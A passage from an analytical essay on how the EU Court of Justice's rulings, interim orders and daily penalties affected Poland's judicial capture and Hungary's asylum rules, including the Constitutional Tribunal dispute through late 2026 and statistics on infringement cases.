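If the answer shows that a national statute conflicts with EU law, the judge must set the statute aside, which means deciding the case as if it did not exist. *Simmenthal*, a 1978 case, concerned the fees Italy charged for health inspections of imported beef. In Italy only the constitutional court could remove such a statute, but the Court of Justice held that any judge, however junior, must set it aside on her own authority, without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to act. This makes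 the channel hard to block, because a government that controls the highest court still has to deal with thousands of judges below it, each of whom can ask the Court questions and set statutes aside.

### A.K. and the Disciplinary Chamber

In A.K. and Others (C-585/18 and two joined cases), three senior Polish judges contested their early retirement. According to eucrim, the Supreme Court's Labour and Social Insurance Chamber would previously have heard such claims, but the 2017 law gave them to the new Disciplinary Chamber. The labour chamber asked the Court of Justice whether the Disciplinary Chamber was independent enough under EU law and, if not, whether the labour chamber could ignore the law that had taken the cases away.

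The three judges argued that the retirement rules discriminated by age, which an EU directive forbids. Their claims therefore fell under EU law, so the Charter's right to an independent tribunal applied. The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 19 November 2019 that a state may not give such cases exclusively to a body that lacks independence. If the Disciplinary Chamber was not independent, the labour chamber had to set the 2017 rule aside and decide the cases itself.

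The Court didn't rule on whether the Disciplinary Chamber was independent. Its Advocate General had advised it to find that the chamber was not, according to Agence Europe's *Court sets out elements to be examined in order to assess independence*, but the judges only listed factors for the Polish court to consider, none of them decisive on its own. These included parliament's choice of the National Council of the Judiciary, the early end of the previous members' terms, and the fact that the chamber consisted only of new appointees.

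This division of labour is normal under Article 267. Because the labour chamber itself ruled on 5 December that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court, the government could not dismiss the finding as the opinion of foreign judges. But this also left Polish judges to face the government's reaction. A clear answer from the Court of Justice would have protected them better, though it might not have changed the result. The Court did rule directly against the Disciplinary Chamber in July 2021, and the chamber went on hearing some of its cases.

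### Judges who applied the ruling

Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn in northern Poland, acted on A.K. the day after the Court decided it. He was hearing an appeal against a ruling by a judge whom the new Council had nominated. To check whether that judge's appointment was sound, he ordered the lower house of parliament to hand over the lists of judges who had supported the candidates for the Council, which parliamentary officials had refused to release. Within days the justice minister ended his temporary posting to the appeal court, and a disciplinary officer charged him. In February 2020 the Disciplinary Chamber suspended him and cut his pay by 40%.

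The chamber used the older disciplinary rules against Juszczyszyn because the muzzle law, which made asking such questions an offence, took effect ten days later. Piotr Gąciarek, a Warsaw judge, refused to sit on a panel with a colleague nominated by the new Council. The chamber suspended him in November 2021, about four weeks after the Court of Justice imposed the million-euro penalty.

Judges also came under pressure for referring questions to the Court of Justice. In 2018 Igor Tuleya, another Warsaw judge, asked the Court whether Poland's new disciplinary rules were compatible with EU law, and a disciplinary officer summoned him to explain himself. In March 2020 the Court declined to answer because the criminal case before him did not depend on the question, but it added that a state may not discipline a judge for referring one. The Disciplinary Chamber lifted his immunity and suspended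 him that November. The official ground was that he had let journalists hear his reasons in a case about a disputed parliamentary vote.

These punishments made the channel riskier for judges to use. A judge considering whether to set aside a Polish law on the judiciary now had to weigh the risk to her salary and career. Meanwhile, the Council went on nominating new judges, who had an obvious personal interest in avoiding questions about its nominations.

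### The Constitutional Tribunal's two rulings

Disciplinary cases could frighten judges, but judges still had a duty to follow the Court of Justice. In 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal tried to remove that duty with two rulings.

The Disciplinary Chamber itself brought the first case, P 7/20. On 9 April 2020, a day after the Court of Justice had ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's disciplinary work, the chamber asked the Tribunal whether the Polish constitution permitted such orders. The Tribunal answered on 14 July 2021 that it did not. According to Wahl's summary, the Tribunal held that interim measures on the organisation of Polish courts went beyond the powers given to the EU and violated Poland's constitutional identity, meaning the core features of the state that its constitution protects. The Court issued its second interim order the same day, but the Tribunal was ruling on the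 first.

Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki brought the second case, K 3/21, in March 2021, a few weeks after the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *A.B. and Others v Krajowa Rada Sądownictwa and Others* (2021). *A.B. and Others* concerned Polish laws that had left unsuccessful candidates for the Supreme Court without an effective way to challenge the Council's choices. The Court held that Polish judges might have to set those laws aside. On 6 October 2021 it decided *W.Ż.*, a case about a judge of the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber.

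The Tribunal ruled the next day. According to XYZ's *Poland's Constitutional Tribunal fails to meet the standards of an impartial court*, it held that the EU treaties rank above ordinary Polish statutes but below the constitution. It declared EU rules unconstitutional to the extent that they let national courts disregard the constitution or apply repealed laws. It also denied Polish courts the power to review how judges were appointed, including the Council's role.

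The Court of Justice had ruled against both applicants. When a judge cited the Court of Justice, the government could now respond with a ruling from a Polish court whose composition the governing party had arranged.

### The ultra vires argument

The Tribunal's position is a version of an older argument that national courts may refuse to apply EU decisions which are ultra vires, beyond the powers the member states gave to an institution. Applied to the Polish judiciary, it runs as follows:

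1. The EU has only the powers that its member states have conferred on it, as Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union provides.
2. The states have not conferred on it the power to organise their courts.
3. When the Court of Justice decides which chamber may hear a case, or lets judges examine each other's appointments, it exercises that power.
4. EU law applies in Poland because the Polish constitution allowed the country to join. The court that guards the constitution may therefore say when the EU has exceeded what Poland agreed to.
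5. A decision outside those powers has no force in Poland, and Polish judges must not apply it.

Nobody disputes the first premise, and the second is true. The third is weak, because checking how a state uses a power is different from taking over that power. For example, member states set their own income taxes, and the Court has ruled for decades against tax rules that disadvantage workers from other EU countries without gaining the power to tax anyone.

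The fourth premise is the serious one. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, published a defence of ultra vires review on the grounds that no treaty provision forbids it. The defence also rests on the argument that national constitutions are the foundation of EU law, so the Court of Justice has no clear basis for treating that law as fully independent of them. The treaties do make the Court responsible for ensuring that the law is observed, and they oblige the highest national courts to refer questions of EU law to it. But no provision explicitly covers what happens if a constitutional court thinks the Court of Justice has exceeded its powers.

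Either solution leaves some court unchecked. If the Court of Justice alone decides how far the EU's powers extend, no other court can correct it. If constitutional courts decide, up to 27 of them can set different limits, and the EU loses its common rules wherever they disagree. Member states can override the Court of Justice by amending the treaties, but only unanimously. Other states have no comparable remedy against a constitutional court that serves its own government. The fourth premise also assumes that the court guarding the constitution is independent, and Poland's no longer was by 2021.

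### Germany and other constitutional courts

Several other high courts claim some power to review EU decisions. In 2012 the Czech Constitutional Court declared a Court of Justice judgment on Slovak pensions ultra vires, and in 2016 Denmark's Supreme Court refused to set aside a Danish law on severance pay. Italy's Constitutional Court objected to a ruling on time limits for prosecuting tax fraud and sent the Court of Justice a second question in 2017, and the Court of Justice modified its position.

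Among the large states, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went furthest in rejecting the Court of Justice's authority. Private citizens challenged the European Central Bank's bond purchases, and the German judges first asked the Court of Justice whether the programme was lawful. The Court approved it in 2018. In May 2020 the German judges held that the Court's reasoning on proportionality was untenable and that its ruling exceeded its powers (ultra vires). They gave the bank three months to show that it had weighed the economic side effects. The bank supplied the documents, and Germany's central bank went on taking part. The Commission opened an infringement case in June 2021 and closed it six months later, after the German government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law.

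The German court had consulted the EU Court of Justice before ruling, objected to one judgment, and set a condition that the EU could meet. It rules against an EU institution only if the institution has obviously exceeded its powers in a way that matters to the balance between the EU and its members. The Polish Tribunal did not consult the Court of Justice in either case and rejected a whole line of its judgments, so the EU could have satisfied the Tribunal only by giving up its review of Polish courts. The Tribunal's rulings also protected the government that had sought them, whereas the German government had defended the bond purchases.

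Even so, the German ruling did harm outside Germany. Morawiecki welcomed it in 2020 as one of the most important judgments in the EU's history. A careful court had shown that refusal was possible, and a government with a compliant court could justify its own refusal in the same terms.

### The Court's reply in C-448/23

The Commission sued over both Polish rulings, and the Court of Justice, sitting as a Grand Chamber, upheld its case in full on 18 December 2025. Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) sets out its answer to the ultra vires argument:

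1. The limits of the EU's powers follow from the treaties, so deciding where they lie means interpreting EU law.
2. The treaties reserve the final interpretation of EU law to the EU's courts.
3. A national court therefore can't determine those limits on its own. If it doubts that an EU act or a judgment of the Court stays within them, it must send a question under Article 267.
4. A state can't escape through its constitutional identity either. Poland freely accepted the Union's values when it joined, and they became binding obligations.

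The reply is consistent but won't persuade anyone who rejects its second step, because the Court relies on its own interpretation of the treaties to establish that its interpretation is final. Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) makes this objection, complaining that the Court has given itself the power to determine the limits of its own authority. The Court does hear sceptical judges, and the Italian case shows that it sometimes changes its mind, but it still decides whether their objections succeed. It also made no exception for courts that behave as Germany's did.

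The Court also found that the Tribunal was not an independent court. It relied on the election of three judges in December 2015, known in Poland as stand-in judges, and on the choice of Julia Przyłębska as the Tribunal's president a year later. The meeting to nominate candidates for president took place the day it was called, with one judge absent. Eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote because they wanted to wait for their colleague, and the candidates went forward without majority support, contrary to the Polish constitution.

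Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, ask whether the Court made a category error by engaging with such a body's rulings at all. If the Tribunal was not a court, its rulings were arguably just acts of the Polish state, and the Court could have condemned them without discussing the main question of who may review EU powers. But that question would then have remained open for every properly appointed constitutional court. By answering it, the Court addressed Germany's constitutional court as well as the Polish Tribunal.

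### Who could carry out the judgment

In an ordinary Article 267 case, the judge who asked the question applies the Court's answer. The December 2025 judgment had no referring judge to apply it. The Court could not remove anyone from the Tribunal or annul its rulings, so carrying out the judgment depended on Polish institutions.

The government's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, promised to comply with the judgment, while a former Law and Justice prime minister called it a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). The government had already decided in 2024 to stop publishing the Tribunal's rulings. Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer, told XYZ he thought this was justified for rulings by panels with stand-in judges but excessive for the others. He wanted a properly composed panel to re-examine the rulings that had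 helped ordinary people, for instance over pensions.

Reform by statute was unlikely because President Karol Nawrocki, elected in 2025 with Law and Justice's support, could veto it. The government's majority therefore filled vacant seats, electing eight of the Tribunal's 15 judges during 2026. Nawrocki refused to receive the oaths of five of them. Those five took their oaths before a notary and sent them to his office, but the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, kept them from hearing cases.

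European bodies sided with the excluded judges. ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?* reports that in May the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to stop obstructing four of them, and that the president's office disputed the court's power to intervene. On 13 October the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found that the president may not second-guess parliament's choice. It also found that if he refused to cooperate, the judges could take the oath without him, provided they observed the formalities.

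The old Tribunal meanwhile defied the Court of Justice again. On 10 September 2026 a panel of five, including Święczkowski, held that no Polish court has to follow the Court on the validity of judges' appointments. Wprost's *TK uderzył w kompetencje TSUE. „Żaden polski sąd nie jest związany* (2026) quotes Stanisław Piotrowicz, the judge who presented the ruling, as saying that the Court's independence was open to serious doubt. Eight weeks earlier, on 16 July, the Court had strengthened its position. According to Rzeczpospolita's legal commentary *TSUE w sprawie wady systemowej*, that judgment means that a serious enough flaw in a judge's appointment can by itself violate the right to an independent court. A Polish judge cannot follow both rulings.

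On 30 October the new judges took over the Tribunal. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five whose oaths Nawrocki had refused, declared Święczkowski and his deputy suspended and took charge, and riot police kept the two men out of the building. Four days later the eight new judges held a general assembly without the other seven. According to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026), an assembly needs two thirds of the Tribunal's judges, normally ten, but those present decided that eight were enough. Eight is two thirds of 12, so it would be enough only if at least three of the absent judges didn't count. Excluding only the two in irregularly filled seats would still require nine.

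The new judges had a better claim to their seats than the stand-in judges of 2015, because parliament elected them to real vacancies. Their method of taking control is harder to defend. The judgment of December 2025 does not settle the question, because the Court established that the Tribunal was not a lawful court without saying who might repair it or how. TVN24's *Sąd dyscyplinarny zdecydował w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego* (2026) reports that on 26 November a panel of three of the new judges suspended Święczkowski for 12 months. He had said the week before that no valid assembly had taken place and that he was not suspended.

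Poland's Supreme Court had already taken the president's side. Under its resolution of 18 November, a ruling is valid only if the Tribunal's judges took their oath in his presence. The resolution also gives effect to 85 rulings that the government has refused to publish, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). Żurek called the resolution invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had adopted it. The court's labour chamber had applied A.K. seven years earlier under the same EU treaties, but many of the court's judges had changed since then. On 30 November Nawrocki vetoed a bill on the status of judges whom the new Council had nominated, and he placed more of them in senior posts at the Supreme Court, according to OKO.press' *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (2026).

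More fines would not fill this gap. The Commission could go back to the Court under Article 260(2), but, as Wahl notes, a penalty would work against a government that is trying to restore the courts. The president and the judges who oppose that government would pay nothing. The Commission has instead urged Nawrocki to accept the eight judges (Fakti, *EC urges Nawrocki to accept eight new judges elected by Polish parliament*, 2026). It is relying on persuasion again because an international ruling gets most of its force from domestic judges who act on it, and when a government captures the courts, the judges it installs remain after it leaves office.

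Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, warns of a lasting legal dualism in which a court's authority depends on which political side one supports. The dispute also affects people with cases before the courts. On 3 December 2026 the European Court of Human Rights awarded one man 44,000 zlotys, roughly 10,000 euros, because stand-in judges had decided his case, according to OKO.press' *ETPCz* (2026). The next day the Tribunal's new leadership announced that it would work through a backlog of 1,200 cases, oldest first, according to Euronews' *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* (2026). The Supreme Court's view is that any Tribunal judgment will be invalid if one of the five disputed judges is on the panel.

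## What the orders and penalties changed in Poland, Hungary and elsewhere

Poland carried out part of what the Court of Justice ordered, usually late and in a narrow form. The table covers the measures on judges but not the Constitutional Tribunal, which the Court condemned only in December 2025.

| Measure | What the Court required | What Poland changed | What remained in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
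| Early retirement of Supreme Court judges | October 2018: keep them in their posts | Parliament repealed the law in November 2018, and the judges returned | The law is gone, but the president has since filled many seats with the new Council's nominees |
| Disciplinary Chamber | April 2020: stop disciplinary cases. July 2021: stop all decisions on judges' status | Parliament abolished it from 15 July 2022 | A successor chamber whose members the president picked |
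| Judges the chamber had suspended | July 2021: suspend the effects of the decisions lifting their immunity | The best-known judges went back to work during 2022 | Each had lost about two years on the bench |
| The muzzle law | July 2021: suspend it. June 2023: final judgment against it | A limited procedure for questioning a judge's independence, from July 2022 | Apparently still on the statute book, though the present government does not use it against judges |
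| Judges nominated by the captured Council | No order; rulings on individual judges and chambers | Nothing by statute | About 3,000 judges |

The reversal of the retirement law protected Poland's Supreme Court for only about 18 months. In September 2018 the Supreme Administrative Court suspended a list of new Supreme Court judges drawn up by the politicised Council. The president appointed them anyway in October, the same month the Court of Justice ordered Poland to keep the old judges. When the First President's term ended in 2020, the Supreme Court's judges cast 95 votes on her successor, according to *Memorandum regarding Ms M. Manowska's membership in your Network* (Pech and Mader, 2026). Włodzimierz Wróbel, an established judge, received 50 and Małgorzata Manowska, one of the October appointees, received 25. The president chose Manowska. Pech and Mader are campaigners who want a European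 network of court presidents to exclude her, but they draw on a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which called the conduct of the October appointments "blatant defiance of the rule of law".

A law of 9 June 2022 replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with a Chamber of Professional Responsibility. Poland's president picked the new chamber's 11 judges from 33 drawn by lot among the Supreme Court's members, and the old chamber's judges could move to other parts of the court. The new chamber did behave differently, and in November 2022 it let the judge Igor Tuleya return to work after a two-year suspension. Another judge, Paweł Juszczyszyn, had returned in May, after the old chamber lifted its own suspension of him in its last weeks. The president of his court then moved him to a different division.

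The muzzle law changed least. The June 2022 law let parties ask for a judge's independence to be examined, but only under narrow conditions. In April 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Poland had made such reviews easier "in certain scenarios", but had only partly shown that it had suspended the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber's sole power to hear complaints about judges.

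No interim order covered the Council, and it went on nominating judges throughout. By late 2026 it had nominated around 3,000 (Notes from Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026), or roughly one a day since 2018.

### Did the daily penalty close the Disciplinary Chamber?

The order of events suggests that the daily penalty led Poland to close the Disciplinary Chamber of its Supreme Court. The government kept the chamber open for more than two years after the EU Court of Justice's first interim order. The penalty began in November 2021, President Andrzej Duda sent parliament a bill to abolish the chamber three months later, and the chamber closed in July 2022.

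The connection looks weaker over a longer timeline. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, said in August 2021 that the government would close the chamber in its existing form. The Commission was threatening to ask for a penalty, but the Court had not yet imposed one, so his promise fits a threatened penalty better than an imposed one. The Commission was also holding back something worth far more than the penalty.

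Poland applied in May 2021 for its share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The Commission withheld approval for over a year, and in October 2021 its president set three conditions: close the chamber, reform the disciplinary rules and start reinstating judges. The Commission approved the plan on 1 June 2022, eight days before parliament's final vote on the law, but would pay nothing until Poland had met the conditions. The plan was worth 35.4 billion euros, including 23.9 billion in grants. By the day of the final vote, the daily penalties had added up to about 219 million euros, less than 1% of the grants. Poland received no regular payment from the fund while Law and Justice governed, because the Commission did not consider the conditions met. The first, 6.3 billion euros, came in April 2024, under the next government.

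The government's later conduct also suggests that the recovery money mattered more to it than the penalty. After abolishing the chamber, it let the penalty run at the full rate for almost eight months before asking the Court to reduce it. Over roughly the same period, it negotiated a further bill with the Commission to unlock the recovery money, whereas a government mainly worried about the penalty would have gone back to the Court first. The bill would have moved judges' disciplinary cases to the Supreme Administrative Court. Parliament passed it in early 2023, but Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal and it never took effect.

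Domestic politics explains much of the delay. After August 2021 the government depended on the votes of a small party led by Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister who had designed many of the court laws and opposed concessions to Brussels. The final law contained amendments his party had demanded. Law and Justice also had growing reason to want the money, with inflation high, an election due in 2023 and the opposition blaming it for losing billions.

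The war in Ukraine is a weaker explanation for the law, because Duda presented his bill on 3 February 2022, three weeks before the Russian invasion. He said it should end the dispute with the Commission and release the recovery money. The war may have changed the Commission's behaviour more than Poland's. Poland was taking in more refugees than any other EU state and had become the main route for aid to Ukraine, which made a long quarrel with it awkward. Two of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, Frans Timmermans and Margrethe Vestager, voted against approving Poland's recovery plan in June 2022 because they thought Poland had done too little.

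Poland's other disputes with the Court do not show that an imposed penalty was what made the difference:

- The government reversed the retirement law within weeks, although nobody had asked for a penalty.
- In the Białowieża forest, logging largely stopped after the Court threatened a penalty, and the Court never had to impose one.
- At the Turów mine the Court imposed 500,000 euros a day, and mining went on. The government did settle with the Czech Republic after four and a half months, for 45 million euros, which is what the penalty was costing it every 90 days.

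The withheld money was probably the main reason for the changes in 2022. The penalty added a smaller and more embarrassing cost. Their effects cannot be separated completely, because both served the same demands and ran at the same time. The Court also contributed more than the penalty. Its orders and judgments had established exactly what was wrong with the chamber, and the Commission turned those findings into conditions for the recovery money. Without them, the Commission would have been withholding 35 billion euros on its own reading of a disputed treaty article.

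The Polish government never paid voluntarily, which probably made the penalty less effective at home. Ministers did not have to budget for a payment or defend it in parliament, and they could denounce each deduction as an injustice to Poland.

### What the 2023 election changed

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk's coalition took office that December. The new government accepted the Court's rulings, which its predecessor had not done despite pressure. In February 2024 the Commission declared the conditions for the recovery money met, although parliament had passed no new law on the courts since the election. It relied on the government's reform plan and changed conduct. In May it ended the Article 7 procedure it had opened in 2017.

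The Commission had reason to reward a government that was trying to comply, but it gave up its strongest means of pressure before Poland had repaired the courts. The plan needed legislation, which the president could veto. Duda did not cooperate, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, has been at least as firm. In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have let judges choose the judicial members of the Council again. He said it could be used to remove judges whom the government fears, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Poland's president vetoes bill restoring courts' independence* (2026). Tusk's majority falls short of the 60% needed to override a veto. Nawrocki offered his own draft and did not rule out a referendum, while the governing parties said they would find a way around him, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi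 sądami?* (2026).

Nawrocki's veto of 30 November 2026 stopped the bill on the 3,000 judges and their rulings. He argued that the bill would "divide judges into better and worse" and interfere with his power to appoint them. *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026), published in Rzeczpospolita the next day, found judges divided. Some spoke of a catastrophe and penalties running to many millions, while others said the courts had been saved from paralysis.

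Both groups have a point, because the problem has grown with time. The 3,000 are close to a third of Poland's judges. Many took up their first post through the only route available, and they have decided a huge number of ordinary cases that nobody wants to reopen. The Court of Justice has also become stricter about the Supreme Court. According to Pech and Mader, it held in November 2024 that a judge of the Civil Chamber appointed in the 2018 procedure did not count as a court and so could not refer questions to it. In September 2025 it held that national courts must treat decisions of the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber as void where the primacy of EU law requires it. Litigants can tell from these rulings which judgments are unsafe, but the rulings do not replace the judges.

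Poland currently pays no penalty for any of this. The daily penalty over the muzzle law ended with the June 2023 judgment, and the Commission has not asked the Court for another. In a poll reported by Notes from Poland in January 2025, 35% of Poles thought the rule of law had got worse in the first year of Tusk's new government, and 24% thought it had improved.

### Hungary after the judgment of June 2024

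Hungary owes a million euros a day, as Poland did, and has owed it for much longer. The daily penalty began on 13 June 2024, and Hungary was also ordered to pay a lump sum of 200 million euros. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had already said that no ruling would change his asylum policy. That summer his chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, threatened to give migrants free transport to Brussels, according to TRT World's *Free 'one-way tickets' to Brussels for refugees trying to enter EU*. The government refused to pay, and the Commission began deducting the money, with default interest, from Hungary's farm and regional funds.

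*Napi egymillió euró ég el Magyarországon* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, counted 860 daily penalties up to 20 October 2026, which came to 1.06 billion euros with the lump sum. The total passed 1.1 billion at the end of November. The article added that, with interest, the actual loss could already have been close to 400 billion forints (roughly 1.1 billion euros) by October, but that nobody had published an exact account.

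Orbán's government did not change the disputed rules in the 22 months between the penalty and the government's defeat in the April 2026 election. The EU was also withholding billions from Hungary, partly over the same asylum rules, so the combination of penalties and withheld funds that led Poland to make concessions in 2022 failed in Hungary. The most plausible explanation is that Orbán had more to lose by giving in. Few Polish voters cared about the Disciplinary Chamber, and the Polish government kept control of the Council after closing the chamber. Keeping migrants out was Orbán's best-known policy, and it remains popular enough that his successor has promised to continue it.

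That successor is Péter Magyar, whose party, Tisza, wants good relations with the EU. Magyar Nemzet's *Migration* (2026) pointed out in May that he would inherit the penalty. The newspaper, which is close to Orbán's party, was warning that Magyar would loosen the border rules, but he has not. Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* reported that in June, with the total at 930 million euros, he would not say when he would act. In September his government extended the migration emergency, on which part of the disputed system rests, to the end of 2026. It let the penalty grow by about 170 million euros between mid-June and the start of December.

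The two sides have discussed a compromise under which Hungary would drop the emergency and the embassy rule. According to Portfolio, the judgment requires Hungary to let people apply for asylum in practice and stay while a court hears their appeal, and bars it from expelling anyone without an individual procedure. Orbán's government extended such expulsions to the whole country in 2017. Police take foreigners without papers straight to the Serbian border, even those who arrived through Romania or an airport, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group cited in 444's *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő* (2026). These requirements do not oblige Hungary to take down its fence or accept every applicant.

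Magyar argues that the ruling belongs to a different legal and political time. On 9 November he told a conference in Berlin that he could not accept it as prime minister, according to TASR's *Magyar chce riešiť dennú pokutu za porušenie azylových pravidiel*. The EU's asylum rules did become stricter on 12 June 2026, and states may now hold some applicants at the border for up to three months while they quickly decide their claims. But the new rules still require a procedure, which Hungary denies people. If anything, they make compliance easier, since Hungary could now keep many applicants in closed centres that the Court might not have accepted in 2020. Népszava reported that Orbán's government had prepared neither the buildings nor the staff for this.

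He also wants some of the money back, perhaps as extra funds for border protection in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Asked about such compensation in September, a Commission spokesperson spoke only about how Hungary could meet the Court's concerns, according to Világgazdaság's *Itt a válasz Brüsszelből* (2026). Gerda Falkner's *A causal loop* (2018) reports that by mid-2017 the Commission had repaid all or part of a penalty in three cases, and that Sweden and Spain had persuaded it to do so out of court. A generous allocation in the next budget could have the same effect as a refund, and other governments would notice.

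An older case suggests how Hungary's penalty might end. Portugal lost a second case in 2008, then repealed the law in question and replaced it. The Commission thought the new law also broke EU law and kept charging the penalty. Portugal sued and won, because the Commission may not rule on a new law that the Court has not yet examined. Hungary might therefore stop its penalty by passing a law whose compliance is still disputed, as long as it removes what the Court condemned. The Commission would then have to start another infringement case over any remaining faults. This gives both sides a reason to agree on the text before Hungary adopts it.

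On 2 December Márton Hajdu, a Tisza member of parliament, said that the Commission could soon end the penalty, while Brussels still insisted on full compliance (Euronews, *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines*, 2026). Later that month, Magyar Nemzet's *Orbán Anita lebuktatta a kormányt* (2026) reported that there was still no agreement. By then Hungary had stopped blocking 6.6 billion euros in military support for Ukraine, and its foreign minister, Anita Orbán, said that lifting the block had cost Hungary nothing.

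The penalty's one visible effect on the new government is in its 2027 budget, which counts on saving 135 billion forints by ending the penalty, about 9% of its planned spending cuts. If there is no agreement, the finance minister will have to find that sum elsewhere. The penalty can only influence a government that treats it as an expense, as Magyar's ministers do. Orbán's ministers treated it as proof of persecution.

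### Penalties since 2000

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 first allowed the Court to fine a state for ignoring a judgment, and Greece was the first state fined, in case C-387/97. The Court had ruled in 1992 against a rubbish dump at the mouth of the Kouroupitos river in Crete, but Greece left it open. In July 2000 the Court imposed a penalty of 20,000 euros a day. Greece closed the dump early the next year, by which time it owed about five million euros. This is among the clearest cases of a penalty working, because Greece had ignored the judgment for eight years and then complied within about nine months of the penalty. The Commission also made compliance easy by ending the penalty once Greece had closed the dump and arranged a temporary replacement. In later cases, the Commission demanded that states clean up illegal dumps as well as close them.

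Falkner read all 32 judgments that the Court gave in such second cases up to the end of 2016, fewer than two a year. The Court imposed a financial sanction in 28. At the end of 2016 the Commission still had ten cases open in which a state had not complied even after the second judgment, up from seven two years earlier. Some of these states had only just lost, but others had not complied for years. Italy's penalty from a judgment of November 2011 was still on the Commission's list in mid-2017.

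Falkner also sorted the 32 cases by the main reason for the breach:

| Main reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The government or its supporters gained from the breach, for example by avoiding costs | 22 |
| Regional authorities, courts or other bodies blocked compliance | 5 |
| EU law required a fundamental change of national policy, or the state acted too late | 3 |
| A genuine disagreement about what the law meant | 2 |

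She inferred the motives from the judgments and related court documents, since no government admits to breaking the law for advantage. She warns that another reader might get slightly different numbers, but the cases are concentrated enough that some errors would not change the overall result. Environmental rules account for 13 of the 32 cases and illegal state aid or protectionism for nine, and in both fields compliance means spending or job losses that voters can see.

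Falkner concludes that most of these breaches would not have ended, or not soon, without penalties. This is an informed judgment about states that had already ignored one ruling for years, but she has no similar group of unpenalised cases for comparison. Her earlier article was more reserved. It found the instrument "significantly less 'hard' than expected", because the Commission used it rarely and alongside publicity and funding, and because penalties "cannot always tame the member states" (Falkner, 2016).

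Later work has mostly confirmed that assessment. The EU's auditors found that some states had paid for several years without ending the breach (European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024)). *Are financial sanctions against Member States effective*, a 2025 law journal article, examines one such case. In 2014 the Commission ordered Greece to recover 135.8 million euros of illegal aid from Larco, a large nickel producer. Greece refused, and in 2022 the Court imposed a lump sum of 5.5 million euros and a further 4.4 million for every six months of delay. At that rate, Greece's payments would take about 15 years to equal the aid. Recovering the money would have bankrupted the company and put 850 people out of work. The article lists these jobs, the workers' protests and the "manageable amount" of the penalties among the reasons for Greece's defiance.

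It concludes that a penalty adds pressure and lets a minister who wants to comply tell voters that the fine left no choice. This fits Hungary in 2026 better than Hungary in 2024, because such a penalty is useful when someone in the government already wants to comply, and Orbán did not.

### Why the penalised cases are the hardest ones

These results come from a small and unusual group of cases. The Commission opened 9,051 infringement cases between 2012 and 2023 and had closed 7,653 of them by the end of 2023, according to the European Court of Auditors. The table shows what stage the closed cases had reached.

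| Last stage before the Commission closed the case | Cases | Share | Years to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 5,645 | 73.8% | 1.2 |
| Reasoned opinion | 1,743 | 22.8% | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit in the Court of Justice | 165 | 2.2% | 2.5 |
| First judgment | 87 | 1.1% | 4.7 |
| Warning letter after the first judgment | 13 | 0.2% | 6.0 |
| Second lawsuit or second judgment | 0 | 0% | |

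None of the closed cases had reached a second lawsuit. Any cases that had were still among the 1,398 open ones. The pattern has continued. The European Commission said that in the first seven months of 2025 it settled 95% of cases before suing.

Governments that broke a rule by oversight, or gain little from the breach, comply after a letter. Those that remain to the end have the most to gain from holding out or the least ability to comply. Falkner's 22 cases of advantage illustrate this. The share of penalised states that comply therefore reflects how penalties work on the most stubborn governments, and is weak evidence of how they affect the rest.

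Suppose governments commit 1,000 breaches. In 900 of them, the government has no strong reason to persist and stops after a letter, whether or not a penalty exists. In the other 100, the government would like to continue. The prospect of a penalty ends 60 of these before the Court can impose one. The Court imposes penalties in the remaining 40, and the government complies in 15. Counting only the penalised cases gives a success rate of 38% (15 of 40), but threatened or imposed penalties end 75 of the 100 breaches that governments would like to continue.

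Crediting penalties with every breach that ended is the opposite mistake, and just as easy to make. Penalties then appear to have solved 975 cases out of 1,000, although 900 would have ended anyway. The Commission's figure of 95% is easy to misread this way. It also counts every closed case as resolved, but the auditors note that the Commission may close a case when a state has fixed only part of the problem, or none of it.

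The Commission's choices also distort the record. Falkner found that each year it had about a hundred cases in which a state had not complied with a first judgment, and took fewer than five back to court. It may have picked the most serious breaches, which would make penalties look weak, or the cases it was surest of winning, which would make them look strong. Its practice also changes. It asked for penalties in 45 of the 82 cases it decided to refer to the Court in 2023, the most in a decade, according to DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people*. Many such requests concern directives that a state has failed to put into national law on time, where a first judgment can already carry a sanction. A government can usually end such a breach by passing one law, so a high success rate in those cases would be weak evidence of how penalties affect a defiant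 government.

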